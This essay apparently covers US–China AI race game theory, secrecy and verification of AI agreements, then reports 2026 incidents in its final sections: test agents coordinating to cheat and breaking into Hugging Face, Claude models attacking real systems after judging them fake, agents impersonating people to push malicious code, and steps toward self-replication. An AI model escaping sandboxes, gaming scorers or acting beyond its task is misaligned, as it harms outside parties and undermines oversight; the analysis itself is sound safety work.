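| Both states hold back | 3 | 5 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In their paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of both states racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain lasting dominance. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because states that cooperate can also work together on safety.

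The last step matters most because, after the first two, a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The conclusion therefore depends on how much states would gain by cooperating, and a government that expects little from cooperation with China could accept the rest of the argument and still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

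*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly concludes that the greater the military advantage superintelligence would give its owner, the more dangerous it is to race for it. The case for racing depends on the belief that this advantage would be decisive. Only a very fast leap in capability could make it so, since a gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But a very fast leap would also leave developers little time to work out how to control the system, and a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be the worst possible one to lose control of. Even if its owner did control it, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's democratic institutions. A rival that expected such an advantage might also start a war to prevent it.

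Katzke and Futerman infer that states could hold back without being certain that their rivals were doing the same. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, a race between both is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a state should hold back when

10p > 2p + 1(1 − p)

which is true if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Inspectors who caught most violations would be quite good enough. With the final numbers in *Against racing to AGI*, the threshold is 1/3. If racing alone were worth 9 in Katzke and Futerman's example, it would be 1/2. Nobody has measured any of these values, so the calculation shows only that the need for trust depends on how tempting it is to race alone.

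Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They cite research showing that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not already part of the wider economy. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions because it would need enormous data centres unlike those used for most civilian AI. But companies already train commercial frontier models in such data centres. Superintelligence, if it can be built, may emerge from successive versions of ordinary commercial products, and inspectors would then have to decide which version violated the treaty.

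### Racing towards a likely catastrophe

*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race to AGI even if they think a catastrophe is likely. A state that holds back gives up the prize, which only the winner gets, and its rival's mistakes could still cause human extinction. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that does not attack can expect to survive.

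Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal version of this argument. Let π be the probability that AGI is safe, V the value of winning, D the cost of a disaster to each state and I the cost of the project. If the winner takes everything, then

leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state prefers to lead whenever πV is larger than I, however terrible the disaster would be. If π = 0.5, V = 100, I = 10 and D = 1,000, leading is worth −460 and following is worth −500, so a rational state deploys a system it expects to do far more harm than good. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region", a phrase the Lowy Institute article also uses.

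The argument works if a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. If the rival would wait, waiting leaves both states where they are now, which is worth 0 and much better than −460. With these numbers, the states are in a stag hunt. Tan assumes the rival will race because he is studying a race already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and restraint can last if the harm from a disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the race has already begun and whether anyone can still call it off. The evidence that China is racing for superintelligence is too thin to show that the pessimists are right.

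A state may still take a large risk on weaker grounds. Katzke and Futerman themselves imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If the government regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will go ahead. The Lowy Institute article goes further by supposing that states see defeat as the worse outcome. Armstrong and colleagues would call this an enmity greater than 1, a case they mention but leave out of their model.

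Concern about safety can speed up a race. A state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If D is 1,000 and a state thinks its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, the premium is 100, as much as the whole prize in the example above. Both states can believe their own system is safer, but at least one must be wrong. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

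His remedies are to make developers pay for the harm they cause and to have the winner share the prize. The incentive to go first disappears as the loser's share approaches half. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a related bargain, in which the lagging state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it, but when the prize is large, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

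### Can a leader afford to be careful?

The formula s = d/e, where s is the leader's level of safety, d is its lead and e is enmity, partly supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei's argument that a large lead leaves time for safety. If enmity is 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can take every precaution without fear of the follower.

But the formula describes a team that already has a lead. A real state has to gain one first, and it may cut safety for years to do so. It would also have to keep the lead long enough to use it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Theft could close a gap even faster. According to *Against racing to AGI*, people generally put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means a company can keep out the best-resourced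 states.

A wide lead may also make the follower more reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a trailing state will not use a risky technology before it catches up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap reduces the danger when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. This effect is absent from the original formula, in which the follower gives up as soon as it cannot gain by overtaking. The argument that a wide lead improves safety is therefore weakest for bitter rivals, the case its supporters mostly have in mind.

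The conduct of AI companies gives some support to both sides. In May 2024 OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, after the team's two leaders resigned. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power and reportedly never delivered it. Tan treats the closure as a sign that companies give up safety for speed. In 2026, however, some laboratories slowed or paused parts of their work even though their competitors were still active. A company in the simplest version of the race would not do that unless it had a comfortable lead.

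One explanation is that companies bear some of the cost of an accident alone. A developer whose agent breaks into another firm's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers while its competitors carry on. That cost does not cancel out in Tan's equations, because only the leader bears it. The pauses also count somewhat against his prediction that smaller disasters will fail to slow the race, though a temporary pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead. The pauses are weaker evidence about governments, because no court is likely to make a great power pay for an AI accident, and a government that believes its survival is at stake may accept losses that would stop a company.

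## Secrecy and what it does to rivals

A competitor in AI can hide a project's existence, its systems' capabilities, its accidents, or its weights and methods. It can hide some of these without hiding the rest. Anthropic keeps its weights secret but publishes a good deal about what its models can do, and a government could admit to having a project while hiding everything it had achieved.

A state that hides a project's existence gives its rivals nothing to sabotage or bargain over, and it avoids questions at home. Harry Truman led a Senate committee that investigated waste in American war spending, yet he learned what the Manhattan Project was building only after he became president in April 1945. Secrecy therefore harms the state's own legislature and public as well as its rivals. A race gives states more reason to hide a project, particularly if they expect a rival to attack it. Companies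 usually want their projects known, because customers and investors won't pay for something they have never heard of.

States in a race have reasons both to hide their capabilities and to exaggerate them, and either leaves rivals badly informed. A government that has found a way into a rival's network has good reason to keep quiet, because it will lose that access once the rival repairs the fault. But a weapon can deter only those who know about it, so governments also have reason to advertise. Khrushchev advertised missiles that he did not have.

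A developer that hides an accident avoids embarrassment, lawsuits and perhaps new regulation. But people who run similar systems, or whose computers the accident has already reached, lose a chance to protect themselves. In 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Australia, where an AI agent attacked health ministry systems in 2026, also got its warning late. A race gives developers more reason to hide accidents, since admitting one may reveal what a system can do and encourage critics who want to slow the project down. Yet a state rarely gains when a rival repeats its accident, so two rivals may find this kind of secrecy the easiest to give up.

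The owner of a model gains from hiding its weights and the methods used to build it, and a race makes both more valuable to the owner and to thieves. The weights are stored in a file that a thief can copy in one go. Employees also take what they know about preparing data and training models to their next job. Secrecy hurts outside researchers, who can study a model only through whatever access the owner grants.

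### Company secrets and state secrets

Companies hold most of the known secrets about frontier AI and would keep many of them even if states were not racing. A state can go further because it can classify information and imprison people who reveal it.

The two kinds overlap when a company tells its government things it keeps from the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. A foreign government can reasonably assume that Washington knows more about these models than other governments do, but it would be wrong to assume that Washington controls them. Earlier that year, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk".

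### How secrecy could feed a race

The argument that secrecy and racing reinforce each other has five steps:

1. States believe that falling behind would be dangerous.
2. Each state hides whatever might help a rival catch up or provoke it into acting.
3. The rival cannot see the hidden work, so it has to guess.
4. Guessing too low seems more dangerous than guessing too high, so the rival assumes the worst.
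5. The rival speeds up its own work and hides more of it, which makes falling behind look more dangerous to everyone.

The argument that secrecy feeds the race is plausible, but it does not always hold. A state that fears falling behind may prefer to exaggerate its strength instead of hiding it. Spies and satellites also reduce how much rivals have to guess. A perfectly kept secret would not feed the race, since nobody reacts to a project they don't suspect. The trouble comes when a secret is badly kept and a rival learns that there is something to fear but not how much. Even then, governments do not always assume the worst. Learning the truth can also fail to calm them. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that discover they are almost level may take bigger risks.

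### Flyorov and the missing articles

Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. In 1942, while serving as a lieutenant, he looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on an atomic weapon and had classified their results, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. That April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to build an atomic bomb.

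Flyorov was right, although the silence could have had other causes. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a claim that the lack of American response to a Soviet discovery about fission helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. He adds that Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler gave the Americans another good reason not to respond.

Stalin also had reports from spies, which were better evidence than the missing articles. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, describes how Soviet spies reported on large British and American projects shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. Until then, people had assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, thought it far too small, and when he asked Lavrenty Beria, the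 head of the secret police, for more support, he pointed to "the colossal development of this work abroad". He was using a rival's secret project to get more resources at home, much as American AI companies have used China.

It would be harder today to infer a secret state project from missing papers, as Flyorov did, because AI companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. A group of well-known researchers who all stopped publishing and left their companies at the same time would be more suspicious.

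### Los Alamos and the bomb of 1949

Soviet intelligence kept gathering information throughout the war. In his *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944), the Soviet commissar for state security confirmed that his service was still seeking details of uranium work abroad. The best information came from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass passed on details of its plutonium bomb. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin already knew about the project.

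The Soviet Union copied the American design for its first bomb and tested it on 29 August 1949. Stalin's spies had learned about the American project while it was still secret from American voters, and historians commonly estimate that the spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two.

Secrecy may have worked better against Germany. In 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, persuaded his colleagues not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies then sabotaged. Historians disagree about how much withholding the measurements mattered. Some think the Germans understood the problem with impurities and rejected pure graphite because of its cost.

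Szilard's attitude was unusual. Physics Today (1976) describes a traditional belief among scientists that secrecy would "not only impede scientific progress but pervert it", because it prevents open criticism. Such criticism might have corrected the German mistake, and it might also correct errors that a country's own scientists make in secret, including errors about safety.

The Soviet atomic test supports the argument that secrecy speeds up a race, though it did so by surprising the Americans rather than by leading them to assume the worst. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, which underestimated Soviet progress. The Americans discovered the test from fallout in the air, and the shock helped to bring about a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The wartime fear of a German bomb, which helped to drive the Manhattan Project, is a better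 example of assuming the worst.

### Bohr's case for openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the Allied project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. He soon concluded that the United States and Britain should talk to their wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, about controlling atomic weapons before anyone used one. In a memorandum to President Roosevelt in July 1944, he warned that any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". Roosevelt and Winston Churchill rejected the idea that September, agreeing to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr did not leak anything to the Soviets. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, Bohr argued that the offer had to come early, because it might look like coercion once preparations for a competition were well advanced.

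After the war, Bohr published these memoranda and renewed his appeal in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). He wrote that "the fear of being left behind" had led various countries to explore the military use of atomic energy in secret. He also thought that new postwar barriers to information had distorted facts and motives and deepened distrust. His account agrees with most of the argument that secrecy feeds a race. He had seen much of what he described, but he was also campaigning for a remedy, in which the countries that had pioneered the technology would be the first to propose full mutual openness.

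Bohr's proposal required states to open their industrial and military work to others, which he thought they would hardly consider without a guarantee of common security. But a state can hardly trust such a guarantee while its rivals keep secrets from it. Bohr hoped that scientists' old friendships across borders might help start the process.

The Soviet Union was the greatest obstacle to Bohr's proposal for openness. *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985) introduced the letter's first publication in Russian, in a Soviet physics journal, 35 years after Bohr wrote it. A government that would not let its citizens read the proposal was unlikely to open its laboratories. Soviet intelligence may also have seen Bohr as someone to exploit. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* puts forward the hypothesis that Kurchatov prepared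 an interrogation of Bohr, hoping to take advantage of scientists' idealism.

China and the United States are open about different things in AI. China's government reveals less about itself than the American government does, but Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly do not. If each country shared only what it is already comfortable sharing, neither would learn what it most wants to know about the other.

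### Restricted models in 2026

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. It then limited access under Project Glasswing to what eventually became about 200 organisations, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). In June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, again for selected users, and Fable 5, a public version of the same model with stronger safeguards.

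Anthropic had told everyone what the model could do, so this is more a restriction on use than a secret. The restriction makes sense because the owners of faulty software need time to repair it before attackers get the same tool. But a government without access learns that the model can break into a great many systems and cannot check whether its own are among them. That is close to the situation that worries a rival most, in which a secret is badly kept.

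At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company complied by disabling both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available.

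The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. According to the company, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and it had revealed only minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Bove reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

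A foreign official who read only about the order might have inferred, as Flyorov did from scientific journals, that the Americans had found something extraordinary and wanted to keep it to themselves. If Anthropic's account is accurate, that inference would have been wrong. The government had given people abroad reason for alarm without enough information to judge the danger.

### The accusations of copying

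On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers and doesn't require stealing its weights. The agencies described millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, many of them through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide a customer's location. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware, which is a much weaker claim than saying it gave the orders.

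Some of the agencies' claims are hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies included GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. They also said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days when Anthropic disabled it in June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot would have had about three weeks of access at most, which is perhaps enough for a late stage of training. These problems do not refute the central accusation, but they are a reason to be cautious about the details.

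Beijing rejected all of it the next day. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "false allegations to smear China" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce replied at greater length in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said that the charge had no basis in fact or law, that companies everywhere use distillation, and that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also objected to security agencies defending the interests of particular companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

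The ministry had argued along similar lines in July. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but called the practice widespread in both countries. The two claims are hard to reconcile. The charge of double standards is only partly persuasive, because using a model that its owner has published is different from disguising one's location to use a closed one. Washington also had commercial reasons to complain. According to AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, many companies prefer Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones.

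A company can keep its weights secret and still lose much of their value by selling access. As one remedy, the agencies suggested that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. This might spoil a copy, but it could also mislead a foreign researcher who was wrongly suspected while testing a model's safety. Diplomacy continued despite the quarrel. Twelve days after the accusation, Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

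### The best case for secrecy

A government can later publish a secret it regrets keeping, but nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. By copying a file, the thief gains the result of enormous spending, and can then train away many of the safeguards and pass the weights to others. Even people who want more openness about everything else therefore have a strong reason to protect weights.

Theft could also make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, if enmity is 0.5 and theft cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The model is crude, but it shows why people who want a lead for safety's sake worry about theft.

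Protecting model weights will probably do little more than delay rivals, if AISI is right that open-weight models may soon catch up in hacking. The reasons for protecting weights also don't justify a government hiding an accident or the existence of a project.

### Why inspection is hard to agree on

Two rivals that want to limit their weapons need a way to catch cheating. But inspectors who look closely enough to catch it may also learn how to copy or defeat the weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main obstacle to arms control. They find evidence of it in the great-power rivalries between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

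The idea is easy to state with two quantities. Let t₁ be the least transparency that would reassure the other side, and t₂ the most that a state can allow without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

t₁ ≤ t₂

Compliance with limits on AI seems harder to verify without exposing secrets than compliance with limits on missiles. An inspector who wants to know whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may need to see the code, the data and perhaps the weights, which are exactly what a spy would steal. Verification therefore requires more access than a state can safely allow. Inspectors could count missiles without learning much about how to build one.

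Nuclear experts faced a version of this problem with warheads, because the measurements that confirm an object is a warhead can also reveal its design. American and Russian scientists worked on equipment that would take the measurements but display only a yes or no. A similar device might lower t₁ for AI. Attached to the chips, it could report whether the computation broke an agreed rule and keep everything else hidden. Both sides would have to trust the device, though each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

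Outsiders can already check some claims about a model without access to its weights. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and that nobody found a jailbreak that worked broadly. The company also plans to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. But the US government took part in those tests and still ordered the suspension soon after the launch. Chinese officials, who did not take part, have even less reason to rely on the results.

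### Finding a hidden project

An agreement would also have to deal with undeclared data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to detect secret violations by states that might spend billions of dollars on cheating. It does not address what happens after a state is caught.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests several ways of looking for hidden sites. Satellites can photograph construction, and infrared images can show heat. Suppliers' records may help, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides AI chips. News reports and social media posts sometimes reveal a building project. Inspectors can then visit suspicious places, and can also check declared data centres for hidden rooms. These methods would struggle to find a site that was underwater, or one that was otherwise well hidden and had strong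 security.

Large clusters are easier to find because they use so much power. A hundred thousand advanced AI chips and their cooling equipment use well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. Roughly 750 chips, the limit in the American rule of November 2026, use about one megawatt, which would not look strange at a large hospital. A state could hide the smaller cluster fairly easily, but it could not train a frontier model there in any reasonable time.

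Using several methods together also helps. If four independent methods each had a 20% chance per year of exposing a hidden site, the site would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of staying secret for one year and a 17% chance of staying secret for two. A careful government would try to defeat all four at once, for example by putting the site underground and buying its parts through front companies, so the chance of discovery would be lower than these figures imply. Even if investigators found the building, they would still have to establish what its computers were doing.

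## What it means for an AI system to escape

An AI system has escaped if, without permission, it acts or runs outside the computers and limits its operator set. An agent that breaks into another company's server has escaped in one sense, but its model still runs in the developer's data centre, where the developer can switch it off. A model that has copied itself to computers abroad has escaped in a much stronger sense, because the developer can't switch off the copy.

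| Degree of escape | Where the model runs | What would end it | Known cases by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action on outside systems | The operator's computers | The operator stops the model | Several |
| Activity that continues after the operator tries to stop it | The operator's computers | The operator removes whatever lets it continue | A limited form, at OpenAI |
| Copying of weights to outside computers | Computers the operator does not control | Somebody shuts down every copy | Only in experiments that instructed models to do it |
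| A self-sustaining population | Many computers with many owners | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear | None |

The table ranks escapes by how hard they are to end, not by how much harm they do. An agent could disable a hospital's computers while its weights stay where they are supposed to be, and an unauthorized copy on a forgotten server might do nothing.

"Self-sustaining" can be defined fairly exactly with a measure borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let R be the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it. If a copy makes one new copy every ten days and survives for eight days on average, R is 0.8. One escaped copy then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) = 5 copies in total, including itself, and the population dies out. If copies survive for twelve days, R is 1.2 and the population tends to grow. Defenders can therefore stop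 the spread without finding every copy at once, as long as they keep R below 1 by making computers harder to enter and finding intruders sooner.

### Theft, open release and deliberate use

An AI system has not escaped when a spy steals the model's weights, because a person controls the stolen copy even though the developer does not. It also has not escaped when a company publishes the weights, because the company allowed people to copy them.

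Theft and publication still make escape easier, because an agent that runs on a published model can download its own weights instead of stealing them.

Hackers or a state may also order an agent to attack somebody. However much damage the agent does, it is acting as its operator wishes. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, makes a similar distinction in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), between people who launch self-copying agents and agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The group thinks that even people with few resources may soon be able to launch self-copying agents.

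A deliberate release can turn into an escape. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had intended and disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Somebody who released a self-copying AI agent could lose control of it in the same way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet and from other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

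According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found each other on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 of the server units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private collections of its source code. They went from a single unit to administrator access in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

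Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI concluded that the agents looked for solutions online in order to cheat.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reached a different conclusion about the motive. It thinks the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. They had little need of an answer key, because within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected this scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags they had obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

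METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts to review. They used AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, and they could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI paid no fee but gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. It could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the report notes any important removal.

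### Did the activity survive an attempt to stop it?

The trouble had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

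On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the store. It took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents built a new message board by a different method and reached the internet again. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

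This is only a weak form of continued activity after an attempt to stop it. OpenAI had tried to repair the environment, not retire the models, and it launched the new agents itself. No agent had to survive a shutdown, and only habits from training and some useful files carried over.

OpenAI began properly containing the incident on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with this family of research models, but it then found one more version running and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI had full authority over its own computers and still took nine days to be sure it had switched everything off. It does not describe any copying of weights to outside computers.

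### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest case was in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

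The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning eventually recognised the company as real, but it continued the attack.
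- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public website, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- A newer research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

Anthropic hopes the last case is a sign of progress but says three isolated incidents cannot establish this. It also says no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The incidents therefore involved only unauthorised action. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches in 2026.

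### The British institute's tests

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents began taking unsanctioned actions during a hacking exercise at AISI, the British government's testing institute. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

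In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alarm and has found no evidence that the agents harmed anyone.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it stresses that none of them broke out of a sandbox. They escaped only in the broader sense that they went beyond what the exercise allowed. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and followed them. As at OpenAI, the activity passed from one agent to the next even though no agent kept running.

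The incident also shows how awkward it could be for states to settle who is responsible. A British government institute was running American companies' models when the models tried to deceive people on an American website.

### Early warnings or badly run tests?

Many specialists blame people. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, told Live Science that humans had set a test that rewarded reaching the objective, relaxed the normal controls and underestimated the model. The agents also reached four accounts on other services. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes a Georgetown University researcher as saying that in several cases "the front door was left open". Anthropic likewise considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

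Some experimental evidence supports this view. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software from its coding product. With these, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than 1% of what it was with the simpler instructions that OpenAI uses for research models.

But faulty set-ups explain how the agents got out better than they explain why the agents carried on. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. At AISI, some agents had faulty instructions implying that no legitimate solution existed, but others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed.

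Training seems to have contributed too. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that the model had probed its surroundings more often as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. A better sandbox would contain this habit but would not remove it.

OpenAI's account also deserves some scepticism because a developer may well prefer a story about ingenious models to one about staff who dismissed an alarm. Lawfare observes that the company's disclosure of the attack described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox.

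The incidents can be read as both test accidents and a warning. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that companies had worked this way for years. But he thinks the models have changed, so mistakes that used to stay inside the laboratory now reach real systems.

These results are mainly a warning about unauthorised action. Six bad runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a low rate that is less reassuring given how many tests a large developer runs. AISI's rate was one in twelve. Neither rate is much evidence of whether a model would try to operate independently of its developer, since all these agents were trying to finish a task they had been given.

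### Can a model copy itself?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent installing a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the weights, the agent's code and the software it needs to run.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates on the institute's tests of the skills a model would need to escape rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Its benchmark, RepliBench, tests parts of the process separately, so a 60% success rate does not mean that a model could escape 60% of the time. AISI divides the process into four stages: obtaining the weights, installing them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and avoiding a return to human control. A model with an independent 60% chance at each stage would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

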